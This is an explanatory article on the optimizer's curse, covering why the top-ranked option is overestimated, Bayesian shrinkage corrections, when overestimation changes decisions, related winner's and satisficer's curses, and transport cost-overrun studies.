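# When Overestimating the Chosen Option Distorts an Agent's Decisions

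## What the optimizer's curse is

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when someone compares several options and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. On average, that option turns out to be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates were made competently and honestly, with no bias high or low for any option. The effect applies to a company choosing among investment projects and to an engineer picking the best-scoring of several machine-learning models. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whether it also leads people to choose badly depends on the kind of decision they face.

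### Options, true values and estimates

An agent (a person, a firm or a program that makes decisions) has n options. Option i has a true value, μ_i. Since the outcome of most choices is uncertain no matter how much one knows, Smith and Winkler take the true value to be the expected value the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. They imagine a $50,000 consulting study of a decision whose true value might cost millions to work out. The agent has only the cheaper study's estimate, V_i, which equals μ_i plus an error. The standard deviation of that error, σ, measures how far off the estimates typically are.

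Estimates are unbiased if their errors average to zero, so that many independent studies of option i would give its true value, μ_i, on average. The agent picks the option with the highest of its n estimates. The agent's expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds that option's true value.

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent chooses the option with the highest one, so it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. This overestimate scales with the error. If three options share a true value μ and their estimates have standard deviation σ, the highest estimate averages μ + 0.85σ (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A firm choosing among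 three equally valuable projects, with a standard error of $10 million on each valuation, would overestimate its chosen project by $8.5 million on average.

Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56σ with two options, 1.54σ with ten, and 2.04σ with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which rounds the last figure to about twice the standard deviation.

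Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal, because then only error determines which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping σ at 1. Their original disappointment figures for this case were wrong because of a fault in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The corrected figures show that disappointment falls as the options move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. At Δ = 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At Δ = 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.07.

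The curse also weakens when the options share errors. Several plans for developing one oil field may all rest on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, and picking the best-looking plan adds little to the overestimate. Errors that run in opposite directions increase the disappointment.

### Why selection turns unbiased estimates into overestimates

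An option can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be high, so choosing the top-ranked option favours good options and overestimated ones. The errors still average zero across all n options, but the agent acts on only one, and that one is more likely than the rest to be overestimated. The underestimates that would offset its error belong mostly to options the agent rejected.

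The optimizer's curse follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. Applying a convex function and then averaging the results always gives at least as much as averaging the inputs first and then applying the function. Suppose two options are both truly worth 0, and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely pairs and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Each option's estimate averages 0, so the higher of the two averages is also 0, and the curse is the difference of 0.5. If the two errors are always identical, the estimates are either both +1 or both −1, and the difference disappears. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the same inequality to show that the absolute value of an unbiased estimate is too large on average. This case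 is closely related because the absolute value of a number is the maximum of that number and its negative.

None of this needs the normal distribution. The general proof, which Ben-Haim sets out, takes two lines. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. The agent picked c, so V_c is at least V_b, and b is truly best, so μ_c is at most μ_b. Therefore

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is b, and the estimate of any option fixed in that way is unbiased. So the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is exactly zero only if the truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate.

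### The prior and the posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. That earlier belief is the prior, a probability distribution over true values. In the simplest case it is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, the same for every option, and the errors are normal too. The expected true value of an option given its estimate, known as the posterior mean, is then

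m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor k is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. If m = 0, τ = σ = 1 and an option's estimate is V = 2, then k = 0.5 and the posterior mean is 1. An estimate of 2 could come from a true value of 2 and no error, from a true value of 0 and an error of 2, or from other combinations. When true values and errors vary equally, the best guess is halfway between the prior mean and the estimate. A more careful study with σ = 0.5 would give k = 0.8 and a posterior mean of 1.6, while a less careful one with σ = 2 would give k = 0.2 and a posterior mean of 0.4. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, uses the same formula to value new business policies and describes it as regression towards the mean.

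If an agent's prior is correct and it chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, its expected disappointment is zero. For any given set of estimates, an option's posterior mean is its average true value across all the situations that would produce those estimates. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, so it picks the same option in all of those situations, and that option's true value averages exactly what the agent expected. This holds for every set of estimates, so it holds overall. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of proper conditioning, because the raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the agent doesn't know, while the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, which it does know.

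Neither that argument nor the formula for k involves the number of options, which can seem odd because the disappointment grew so fast from three options to thirty. The table shows the case where m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. The raw estimates now have a standard deviation of √2 because both the true values and the errors vary.

| Options examined | Average highest estimate | Average posterior mean of that option | Its average true value |
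|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

A longer list of options produces a higher top estimate, and halving a higher estimate subtracts more from it. The correction therefore grows with the number of options, without the agent having to count them.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked this by simulation, with τ = 1 and σ = 2, so k should be 0.2. He generated 1,000 batches of ten options. He took one option at random from half the batches and the option with the highest estimate from the other half, then fitted a line relating true values to estimates in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the selected ones, a difference he attributes to chance. The selected options had higher estimates and higher true values, but an estimate of a given size predicted about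 the same true value, on average, in both groups.

All of this assumes that the agent knows σ and that its prior matches the distribution the options' true values come from, which is a lot to assume. In the row for ten options, suppose the agent believes that τ is 2 when it is really 1. It uses k = 0.8, expects 1.74 from its choice and gets 1.09. If its prior is too narrow instead, say τ = 0.5, it expects only 0.44 and still gets 1.09. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that priors are usually too wide rather than too narrow, because people who know little tend to adopt wide ones. The correction then removes only part of the curse.

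The prior must also describe how the options' true values are related. Senn considers a batch of similar drugs in which the best-looking drug has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1 (with m = 0, τ = 1 and σ² = 1/2). If the true values are independent, the posterior mean of the best-looking drug is 2, whatever the other estimates are. If the drugs are all equally good, the other estimates are also evidence about this one, and his formula gives about 1.27 for a batch of five and 1.01 for a batch of a hundred. In that case the number of options does matter, and applying a fixed k to each option separately no longer gives the posterior mean. Senn finds it disturbing that the answer depends so much on a feature of the prior that has no effect when only one drug is under study.

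Even a correct prior does not guarantee an accurate expectation for any single decision. An agent with the prior from the table (m = 0, τ = 1) that faced Smith and Winkler's three worthless options would still expect about 0.42 and get 0. Its expectations are right on average over many decisions whose true values vary as the prior describes.

### Where the idea came from, and the winner's curse

People described the optimizer's curse before it had that name. In 1974 Brown published a short note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. As Rasmusen summarizes it, the projects a firm adopts will seem to have had overoptimistic estimates because the firm doesn't adopt projects with low ones. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about the resulting gap between outcome and estimate, which they called "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler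 used that term, showed how large the effect can be, and proposed the Bayesian correction. Others seem to have had the same idea around that time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper with much the same content that its author co-wrote, which came out a year later and gathered three citations in twenty years.

The name echoes the winner's curse, an auction effect described in 1971 by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains it with their case. Several oil companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Each company gets an unbiased estimate from its own experts. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract's value. Thaler also reports an experiment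 by Bazerman and Samuelson in which business students bid on jars worth $8 each. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

Both effects come from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. In the auction, different bidders estimate the value of a single object, whereas in the optimizer's curse one agent estimates the values of different options. The two effects need different corrections because a bidder doesn't know the others' estimates, so it learns something new about the tract when it wins, and the news is worse the more bidders there were. An agent choosing among its own options learns nothing new from seeing which one ranks first, since it already had all the estimates.

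### Disappointment, regret and distortion

Disappointment is the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. In Smith and Winkler's example, the disappointment averages 0.85, but the regret is always zero because all three options are worth the same.

Comparing two agents with the same estimates and background knowledge can show whether the curse harms decisions. The naive agent treats its raw estimates as if they were posterior means. The corrected agent calculates the posterior means and uses them to decide. A distortion occurs when the two agents' decisions differ.

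Many bad choices are not distortions, because the agent would have made them even after correcting its estimates. Let m = 0 and τ = σ = 1 again, with two options whose estimates are 2 and 1.5. The posterior means are 1 and 0.75. The naive agent and the corrected agent both take the first option, because the correction doesn't change the order of options that have the same prior and the same σ. If the true values are 0.6 and 1.1, both agents have chosen the worse option and have a regret of 0.5. The naive agent is more disappointed, because it expected 2 and the corrected agent expected 1, but their choices are equally bad. The mistake came from noise in the estimates, so the remedy is better estimates.

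Now suppose that the estimate of 1.5 came from a more careful study, with σ = 0.5. Its posterior mean rises to 1.2. The naive agent still takes the first option, but the corrected agent takes the second. This is a distortion, and it lowers the naive agent's expected value by 0.2. It counts as a distortion even if the naive agent's option happens to turn out better, because the definition compares the agents' decisions, not their outcomes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that with a correct prior the corrected agent does at least as well on average, because the naive agent's choice can never have a higher posterior mean than the corrected agent's choice from the same estimates.

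## Why an inflated estimate can leave the choice unchanged

In many decisions the naive agent and the corrected agent choose the same option, so the naive agent loses nothing by overestimating it. Suppose a city has to replace a bridge, and its engineers estimate the net benefits of three designs at $40 million, $34 million and $25 million. If the prior mean is $20 million and the shrinkage factor is 0.5, the posterior means are $30 million, $27 million and $22.5 million. The first design ranks highest either way, so a naive council and a corrected one would both build it, though the naive council would expect $10 million more in net benefits than it should.

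### Four premises and a proof

The naive agent and the corrected agent are certain to choose alike if four premises hold:

1. The agent must take exactly one of the options it assessed.
2. All the estimates are equally reliable, and all the options share one prior.
3. The payoff depends only on which option the agent takes.
4. Once the agent has ranked the options, nobody uses the estimates again.

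The proof uses each of them. Because the agent must take exactly one assessed option, its only possible decisions are options 1 to n. Because the payoff depends only on which option it takes, the naive agent compares these decisions by their estimates, V_i, and the corrected agent compares them by their posterior means, m + k(V_i − m). Because the options share one prior and one σ, they also share m and k. For any two options i and j, the posterior means therefore differ by

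[m + k(V_i − m)] − [m + k(V_j − m)] = k(V_i − V_j).

Since k is positive, this difference has the same sign as V_i − V_j, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest posterior mean, and both agents choose it. If two options tie for the highest estimate, their posterior means tie too, and the agents still agree as long as they break ties in the same way. Nobody uses the estimates again, so nothing after the choice can differ either.

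The size of k doesn't affect the choice. An agent that shrinks its estimates by far too much or too little still picks the same option, so it can choose well without knowing τ or σ and needs them only to predict how much value to expect from that option.

The result also holds when the options' true values are related. In Senn's batch of similar drugs, the estimates of the other drugs change what one should expect from the best-looking drug, but they shift every drug's posterior mean by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In the extreme case where all the drugs are equally good, the posterior means are equal and no choice is wrong.

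If the errors are normal, a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean, whatever the shape of the shared prior. But this can fail if some errors are enormous. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most studies have σ = 1, but 5% contain a blunder that raises σ to 10, and the agent can't tell which ones. An estimate of 2 almost certainly comes from a sound study, and its posterior mean is 0.98. An estimate of 8 almost certainly comes from one with a blunder, and its posterior mean is 0.08. The naive agent chooses the option estimated at 8 and the corrected agent chooses the one estimated at 2, even though neither had any reason beforehand to trust one study more than the other. So equal reliability is enough only if a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean.

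### Decisions that break a premise

The council may be free to build nothing and spend the money elsewhere, where it would bring $32 million. If the council accepts the estimate that the design will bring $40 million, it still builds. If it corrects that estimate to $30 million, it spends the money elsewhere. An inflated estimate can cause the same mistake in any decision about whether to act at all.

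Estimates also differ in reliability. If the city has built the $34 million design many times, that estimate needs less correction, and the design may rank first once the estimates are corrected. The same can happen whenever an agent compares a new option with a well-understood default.

When the agent also decides how much to commit to an option, the payoff depends on that amount as well as on which option it chooses. A council that expects $40 million might pay for a wider bridge than one that expects $30 million.

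Finally, people often use an estimate for more than ranking. The council might compare its $40 million estimate with what another round of designs would probably produce, and stop looking for a better design too early. It might have to buy land before it settles on a design, and pick the site whose best bridge has the highest estimated value. Or it might report the $40 million to a government department that has to approve the plan.

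When a premise fails, a distortion is possible but not guaranteed. For example, if the money would bring only $25 million elsewhere, both councils would build the bridge.

### Whether the curse counts against expected-value reasoning

Critics sometimes raise the optimizer's curse against people who make decisions by calculating expected values. One reply is that the curse changes the estimate of the chosen option but not the choice. On this view, the criticism is fair when someone announces how much good their favourite option will do, but not when they only pick that option.

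The argument that an inflated estimate leaves the choice unchanged assumes equally robust evidence about every option. People often know much more about some options than about others, and the optimizer's curse then inflates the poorly supported estimates most. A proper Bayesian correction would push them towards the options with better evidence. Smith and Winkler similarly noted in their 2006 paper, in a passage that Ben-Haim reproduces, that correcting the estimates may change what an analysis recommends.

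These positions are mathematically compatible, since each is right about the decisions it describes. The dispute is about how often real decisions satisfy the premises. Evidence is probably rarely equally good for options as different as a vaccination programme and a research institute.

A thought experiment with two programs shows how little the estimated values matter when all four premises hold. The first program picks the better of two options, with occasional mistakes, but never puts a value on either. It can't suffer from the optimizer's curse because it never expects any particular value. The second program has the same information and makes the same errors, but also calculates values. Both programs pick the same options and get the same results, although only the second overestimates what it picks.

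The program without numbers will also tend to choose options that merely look good, and so do worse than it could have. That loss is regret from noisy comparisons, and the program with numbers has exactly as much of it.

A program that ranked bridges without estimating their value couldn't tell a council whether even the best one was worth building, or how wide to build it, because those decisions take more than a ranking. The ranking could also be wrong if the evidence was more reliable for some bridges than for others. If the program ignored those differences, it would favour the options with the largest errors, as a naive agent does.

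### Disappointment without bad choices

Disappointment is a poor guide to how badly an agent has chosen. The table uses the earlier example of three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimates with σ = 1. The disappointment figures and the chances of picking the best option come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The average regret follows from the same assumptions.

| Separation (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option | Average regret |
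|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

At a separation of 0, the options are equally good, so the 33% is only the chance of picking any particular one. Smith and Winkler called this "in a sense, the worst possible case". That is true for disappointment, but there is no regret, because no choice can be wrong.

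As the options move apart, disappointment falls steadily, while regret first rises and then falls. When the separation grows from 0 to 0.8, disappointment drops by about a quarter and regret climbs from zero to roughly its peak. Regret is highest at intermediate separations because a mistake makes little difference when the options are close together, and mistakes are rare when the options are far apart.

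At a separation of 1, the naive agent picks the wrong option 27% of the time. A corrected agent with the same prior for all three options would make all the same mistakes, so none of the regret in the table comes from distortion.

### The global and the selective winner's curse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give exact terms for this difference between disappointment and regret. They study randomized experiments in which a firm or a government tries several treatments on different groups of people and then adopts the one with the best average result. In this field the optimizer's curse often goes by the name of the winner's curse, and Berman and colleagues point out that people use that name for different quantities. If c is the chosen treatment and b is the truly best one, they define

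- the selective winner's curse as V_c − μ_c, the estimate minus the chosen treatment's true value;
- the global winner's curse as V_c − μ_b, the estimate minus the best treatment's true value;
- regret as μ_b − μ_c.

The average of the selective winner's curse is the expected disappointment. (Usage varies: Ben-Haim uses the word "regret" for disappointment.) Subtracting one curse from the other cancels the estimate and leaves

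selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

Suppose a good treatment has a true value of 1 and a useless one has a true value of 0, but an experiment estimates the good treatment at 0.8 and the useless one at 1.3. The experimenter adopts the useless treatment, expects 1.3 and gets 0, so the selective curse is 1.3. The best available value was 1, which is 0.3 below the estimate, so the global curse is 0.3. The regret is the selective curse minus the global curse, or 1. If the experiment had instead estimated the good treatment at 1.3 and the useless one at 0.8, the experimenter would have chosen the good treatment, both curses would be 0.3, and the regret would be zero.

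The identity also means that no correction made after the choice can remove both curses unless the chosen treatment is as good as the best one. Once the experimenter has adopted the useless treatment, reporting its value as 0 would remove the selective curse but leave a global curse of −1, while reporting it as 1 would remove the global curse but leave a selective curse of 1.

With unbiased estimates, the global curse is at least zero on average, because the highest estimate is never lower than the estimate of the best option, which is right on average. Average regret therefore can't exceed average disappointment. A naive agent whose average disappointment is small must be choosing well, but an agent whose average disappointment is large can be choosing well or badly. This bound applies only to raw estimates, since an agent that corrects its estimates expects no disappointment but still has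 some regret.

The identity may also explain the wrong figures in Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper. At separations of 0.4, 1 and 2, subtracting the average regret from the corrected disappointment gives a global curse of 0.51, 0.22 and 0.05, the same figures that the 2006 paper printed as disappointment. The faulty simulation seems to have compared the highest estimate with the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's.

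### Which correction serves which goal

Berman and colleagues used simulations to compare methods of correcting the winner's curse. In the main set, each experiment split 20 to 100 people equally between two treatments and drew their outcomes from normal distributions. The treatments' true means differed by zero to one standard deviation of the individual outcomes (a Cohen's d of 0 to 1). The researchers ran 20,000 experiments for each combination of settings.

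The uncorrected method, which they call the plug-in estimator, reports the winner's raw average. They compared it with several corrections:

- Sample splitting picks the winner using half the data and estimates its value from the other half, which played no part in the selection.
- Cross-fitting does the same thing twice, swapping the halves, and averages the two results. The halves may pick different winners, in which case the result mixes the values of two treatments.
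- Bootstrap methods draw many new samples from the data to see how far the highest average tends to overshoot, and subtract that amount.
- Bayesian shrinkage pulls each treatment's average towards the overall average, and uses the data to decide how far.

They also tested two methods for producing 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. A hybrid method by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey adjusts for the treatment having ranked first. Berman and colleagues' own method, which builds on a technique called empirical likelihood, first tests whether the treatments are tied and widens the interval if they seem to be.

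They judged the methods on seven targets. Six were the average error, mean squared error and confidence interval reliability for each of the two curses, and the seventh was regret. The table gives their main recommendations.

| Goal | No gap (d = 0) | Small or moderate gap (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Large gap (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No average error about the chosen treatment | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
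| No average error about the best treatment | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Low mean squared error | Bootstrap | Bayesian shrinkage or no correction | No correction |
| Reliable confidence interval | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or the hybrid method | No correction |
| Low regret | Makes no difference | No correction | No correction |

The corrections help most when the treatments are similar and the data are noisy, because the winner's curse is largest then. When the gap between treatments is large, the best treatment usually wins and its raw average is nearly unbiased, so a correction mostly adds noise.

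No method had lower regret than choosing by the raw averages. Bootstrap corrections had the same regret because they adjust the winner's reported value without changing which treatment is chosen. Bayesian shrinkage can't reverse the order of two treatments either, because it pulls both averages towards their midpoint and at most makes them equal.

Sample splitting made regret worse, because it uses only half the data to pick the winner. If n people receive each treatment, the gap between the true means is g and individual outcomes have standard deviation s, then average regret is

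g × Φ(−g / (s√(2/n))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is the size of the mistake multiplied by its probability. With 50 people per treatment and a gap of half a standard deviation, the raw averages pick the worse treatment 0.6% of the time. With 25 people per treatment, the figure is 3.9%. An experimenter who splits the sample gets an unbiased estimate of the winner's value but has about six times as much regret.

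The pattern was similar when Berman and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes and experiments with up to four treatments. They also simulated tests on Optimizely, a commercial platform for comparing variants of a product on live users. They split 5,700 visitors evenly among two to ten variants. In this simulation, 82% of the variants had no effect, and the effects of the rest had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Cross-fitting had the least average error when there were few variants, and Bayesian shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. The raw averages had the lowest regret throughout.

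These results fit the proof. The experimenter had to pick one treatment, the groups were of equal size, and regret depended only on which treatment was chosen, so no correction could produce a better ranking. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about experiments with groups of very different sizes, where shrinkage could change the ranking.

Berman and colleagues also argue that a correction can make a decision worse. In what they call a champion-challenger experiment, a firm already uses a well-tested version of its product, the champion, and will switch to a challenger only if it is confident that the challenger is better. Removing the bias from an estimate usually increases its variance. The confidence interval may then be so wide that the firm rejects a challenger it should have adopted.

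Suppose the best challenger beats the champion by 2 percentage points in the experiment, with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points, and the firm switches. If the firm had split its sample, the standard error would have been about 1.3. Even with the same estimate, the interval would have run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the firm would have kept the champion. If the challenger really is 2 points better, the firm would have lost those 2 points by splitting its sample to correct for the winner's curse.

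Berman and colleagues did not simulate this adoption decision, so how often it goes wrong is unknown. The problem also depends on the firm's rule, which requires an interval that excludes zero, and on a correction that sets data aside. A firm that decided by posterior means could use all its data and would switch whenever the challenger's expected advantage exceeded the cost of switching. But it would need a good prior, and Berman and colleagues warn that an experiment with few treatments gives only a rough idea of how much true values vary. Shrinkage towards the overall average can then undervalue a challenger that is far better than the rest.

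## Deciding whether to act at all

Overestimating the best option can lead an agent to act when it should do nothing. The value of doing nothing sets a threshold, t, that an option must exceed to be worth taking. If the agent knows t exactly, correcting its estimates of the other options leaves t unchanged, so an option estimated above t before the correction may be below it afterwards. If the value of doing nothing is uncertain, that estimate may need correcting too.

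### The shifted threshold

The corrected agent acts if the posterior mean of its best option exceeds the threshold:

m + k(V − m) > t.

Solving for V gives the estimate that an option has to beat:

V > t', where t' = m + (t − m)/k.

The naive agent acts whenever V exceeds t, so the two agents disagree when the best estimate falls between t and t'. Since k = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the distance between the two thresholds is

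t' − t = (t − m) × σ²/τ².

The overestimate is large when the estimates are noisy compared with the spread of true values, and when a typical option is far from worth taking.

If the prior mean is below the threshold t, t' is higher than t and the naive agent acts too often. In the bridge example, the prior mean is $20 million, k is 0.5, and t is $32 million, the value available elsewhere. This makes t' 20 + 12/0.5, or $44 million. The best design's estimate of $40 million lies between t and t', so only the naive council builds.

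If the prior mean is above the threshold, t' is lower than t and the naive agent acts too rarely. Suppose the money would bring only $10 million elsewhere, which makes t' zero, and the best design has an estimate of $5 million. The naive council turns it down because it again fails to shrink its estimate towards the prior mean, and this time the estimate is too low. The corrected council expects $12.5 million from the design, because bridges in this city are usually worth more than $5 million, and builds it.

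When the prior mean equals the threshold, t' equals t and overestimation doesn't distort the decision, however noisy the estimates are. Let m = t = 0 and τ = σ = 1, and suppose the naive agent considers one option at a time. It accepts half of them, expecting an average of 1.13 from each accepted option but getting 0.56. The corrected agent accepts the same options.

### How often the naive agent acts wrongly

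Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a new product, and launching nothing is worth zero. The true values of its ideas average −$1 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, so most would lose money. The company's estimates of these values have a standard error of $1 million. In millions, m = −1, τ = σ = 1 and t = 0, so k = 0.5 and t' = 1. The company should launch its best idea only if the estimate exceeds $1 million, whereas a naive company launches anything with a positive estimate.

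The estimates have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the best of n estimates falls between 0 and 1, where only the naive company launches, is

Φ(2/√2)ⁿ − Φ(1/√2)ⁿ = 0.921ⁿ − 0.760ⁿ.

| Ideas assessed | Naive company launches | Corrected company launches | Only the naive company launches | Average loss when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 8% | 16% | $0.28 million |
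| 6 | 81% | 39% | 42% | $0.24 million |
| 10 | 94% | 56% | 38% | $0.21 million |
| 30 | almost 100% | 91% | 9% | $0.12 million |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.03% | $0.04 million |

With one idea, the estimate is usually negative and neither company launches. A few more ideas raise the best estimate, often into the range between 0 and 1, and the error rate peaks at six ideas. After that, more ideas tend to push the best estimate past 1, where launching is right. With a hundred ideas, both companies almost always launch, and they launch the same product.

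The loss from each error is limited. An idea with an estimate of V has a posterior mean of (V − 1)/2, so the ideas that only the naive company launches have expected values between −$0.5 million and zero. In general, the expected loss from wrongly acting is at most (1 − k)(t − m). This loss is smaller on longer lists because when the best estimate falls below t', it tends to be just below it.

Small losses can still add up to more than the company gains. With one idea at a time, the corrected company makes an average of $25,000 per decision and the naive company loses $20,000, so the naive company would do better never to launch anything. With six ideas, the corrected company averages $136,000 and the naive company $35,000.

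When the company knows the prior, the best of a hundred ideas has to clear the same bar, t', as an idea that came in alone, because the shrinkage formula doesn't depend on the length of the list. A longer list changes only how often the best estimate falls between t and t'. A company that raised its bar to $2 million for long lists would reject ideas that were worth launching.

The other estimates do matter if the company has to learn the prior from them. If a hundred estimates average −$3 million, a typical idea is probably worth about that much, and t' rises to $3 million. A long list of better ideas would lower t'.

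Wrongly refusing to act is mainly a problem when the list of ideas is short. Suppose typical ideas are good, with m = 1, so that t' = −1. The naive company then wrongly refuses 16% of the time with one idea, 5% with two, and almost never with six, because at least one of the six estimates is nearly always positive.

### The satisficer's curse

An agent can overestimate the options it accepts even if it never ranks them. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue an uncertain prospect whenever they choose it because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. (A satisficer is someone who settles for an option that is good enough.) For example, if a firm promotes everyone who has an excellent year, many of them will do less well afterwards because some were lucky.

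Suppose an agent makes unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1, then accepts any option whose estimate is above 0. If an option's true value is 1, the agent accepts it in 84% of cases and overestimates it by an average of 0.29 when it does. If the true value is −1, the agent accepts the option in only 16% of cases, but then overestimates it by an average of 1.53. The overestimate is larger for the bad option because the agent accepts it only when the error is greater than 1.

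Marks considers the satisficer's curse the most general of the three because it requires only one option and a threshold, while the winner's curse requires rival bidders and the optimizer's curse requires several options. This is plausible, since even the top-ranked option has passed a kind of threshold, the second-highest estimate. But the claim is only about overvaluation, and whether the agent also accepts the wrong options depends on where the prior mean lies, as the case with m = t showed.

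In science the usual threshold is statistical significance, which roughly means an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plotted more than a million results from the medical database Medline and found a striking shortage of nonsignificant ones. They proved that significant results exaggerate effect sizes on average, and that the exaggeration grows with the standard error and the threshold. Under their assumptions, an effect as large as its standard error reaches significance in about 17% of studies, and those studies report it at about 2.5 times its true size on average. Drug companies face the same problem when they use a promising early trial to decide whether to run a large one.

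Van Zwet and Cator show that, with a correct normal prior centred on zero, raw estimates become more exaggerated as the threshold rises, while the average error in the size of the shrunken estimates (posterior means) disappears. A stricter threshold is therefore no substitute for shrinkage if the aim is an accurate estimate.

Raising the bar can be a good substitute if the only aim is a good decision. When the company considers one idea at a time and raises its bar from $0 to $1 million, the average true value of the products it launches rises from −$0.08 million to $0.32 million. The launches also disappoint the company more, because its average overestimate of them grows from $0.92 million to $1.32 million.

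### Cost overruns in transport projects

Roads and railways often cost more and bring fewer benefits than planners forecast. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes can't explain this, because honest forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. They concluded that promoters deliberately misrepresent their projects.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that honest errors need to balance only across all the projects that planners assess. Governments build only some of those projects, and nobody finds out what the rejected ones would have cost. In their model, each forecast contains a random error, and a more favourable forecast makes a government more likely to approve a project, though the government can also have other reasons to approve it. They prove that the forecasts of approved projects will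 still be too favourable on average, and that a stricter approval threshold increases this bias.

One simulation tested how large the effect could be, using the 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. It treated the official benefits and costs as the true ones, added random errors to produce forecasts, and then selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios.

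When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. When the standard deviation was 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. Eliasson and Fosgerau also made selection more competitive by copying the list ten times and selecting a tenth of the resulting 4,610 projects. With a standard deviation of 40%, costs then exceeded forecasts by almost 40%, and forecast benefits were almost 30% too high. The gaps also grew when the projects were more alike. For comparison, a review of 21 studies of real projects found average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%.

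So selection alone could produce overruns of the size that researchers observe. Such overruns therefore don't by themselves show that promoters were dishonest, though Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that some do deceive. The two researchers had to assume the size of the forecast errors because they had no data comparing forecasts with outcomes for both accepted and rejected projects. Treating the official figures as true may have made the effect look too small, because those figures contain errors that probably make the projects seem more different from each other than they are.

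Their model predicts that if forecast errors simply add to true payoffs, the overestimate will be smaller for projects that turn out better. Researchers could test this on completed projects alone, but the test might not settle the dispute, because promoters who lie most about their worst projects would produce the same pattern.

Even when the forecasts were very noisy, the 100 projects selected in the simulation had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than the full list, and they included a large share of the truly best 100. This counts against Flyvbjerg's argument that such large errors make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove more generally that selected projects are better on average than random ones, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts.

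This is good evidence that noisy forecasts can rank projects usefully. It is weaker evidence on whether a government should build the projects at all, because the simulated planners always built 100. Some governments add a standard percentage, called an "uplift", to cost forecasts to allow for overruns. Applying the same uplift to every project leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't improve the choice of which 100 to build, although it does help with budgeting. Using different uplifts for different types of project can improve the ranking if some types have larger overruns than others.

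Even raising every cost forecast by the same percentage can change decisions if a government builds every project whose benefits exceed its costs. A railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 looks worth building. But if similar railways usually cost 30% more than forecast, the ratio falls to about 0.92, and the government should not build the railway.

### The unilateralist's curse

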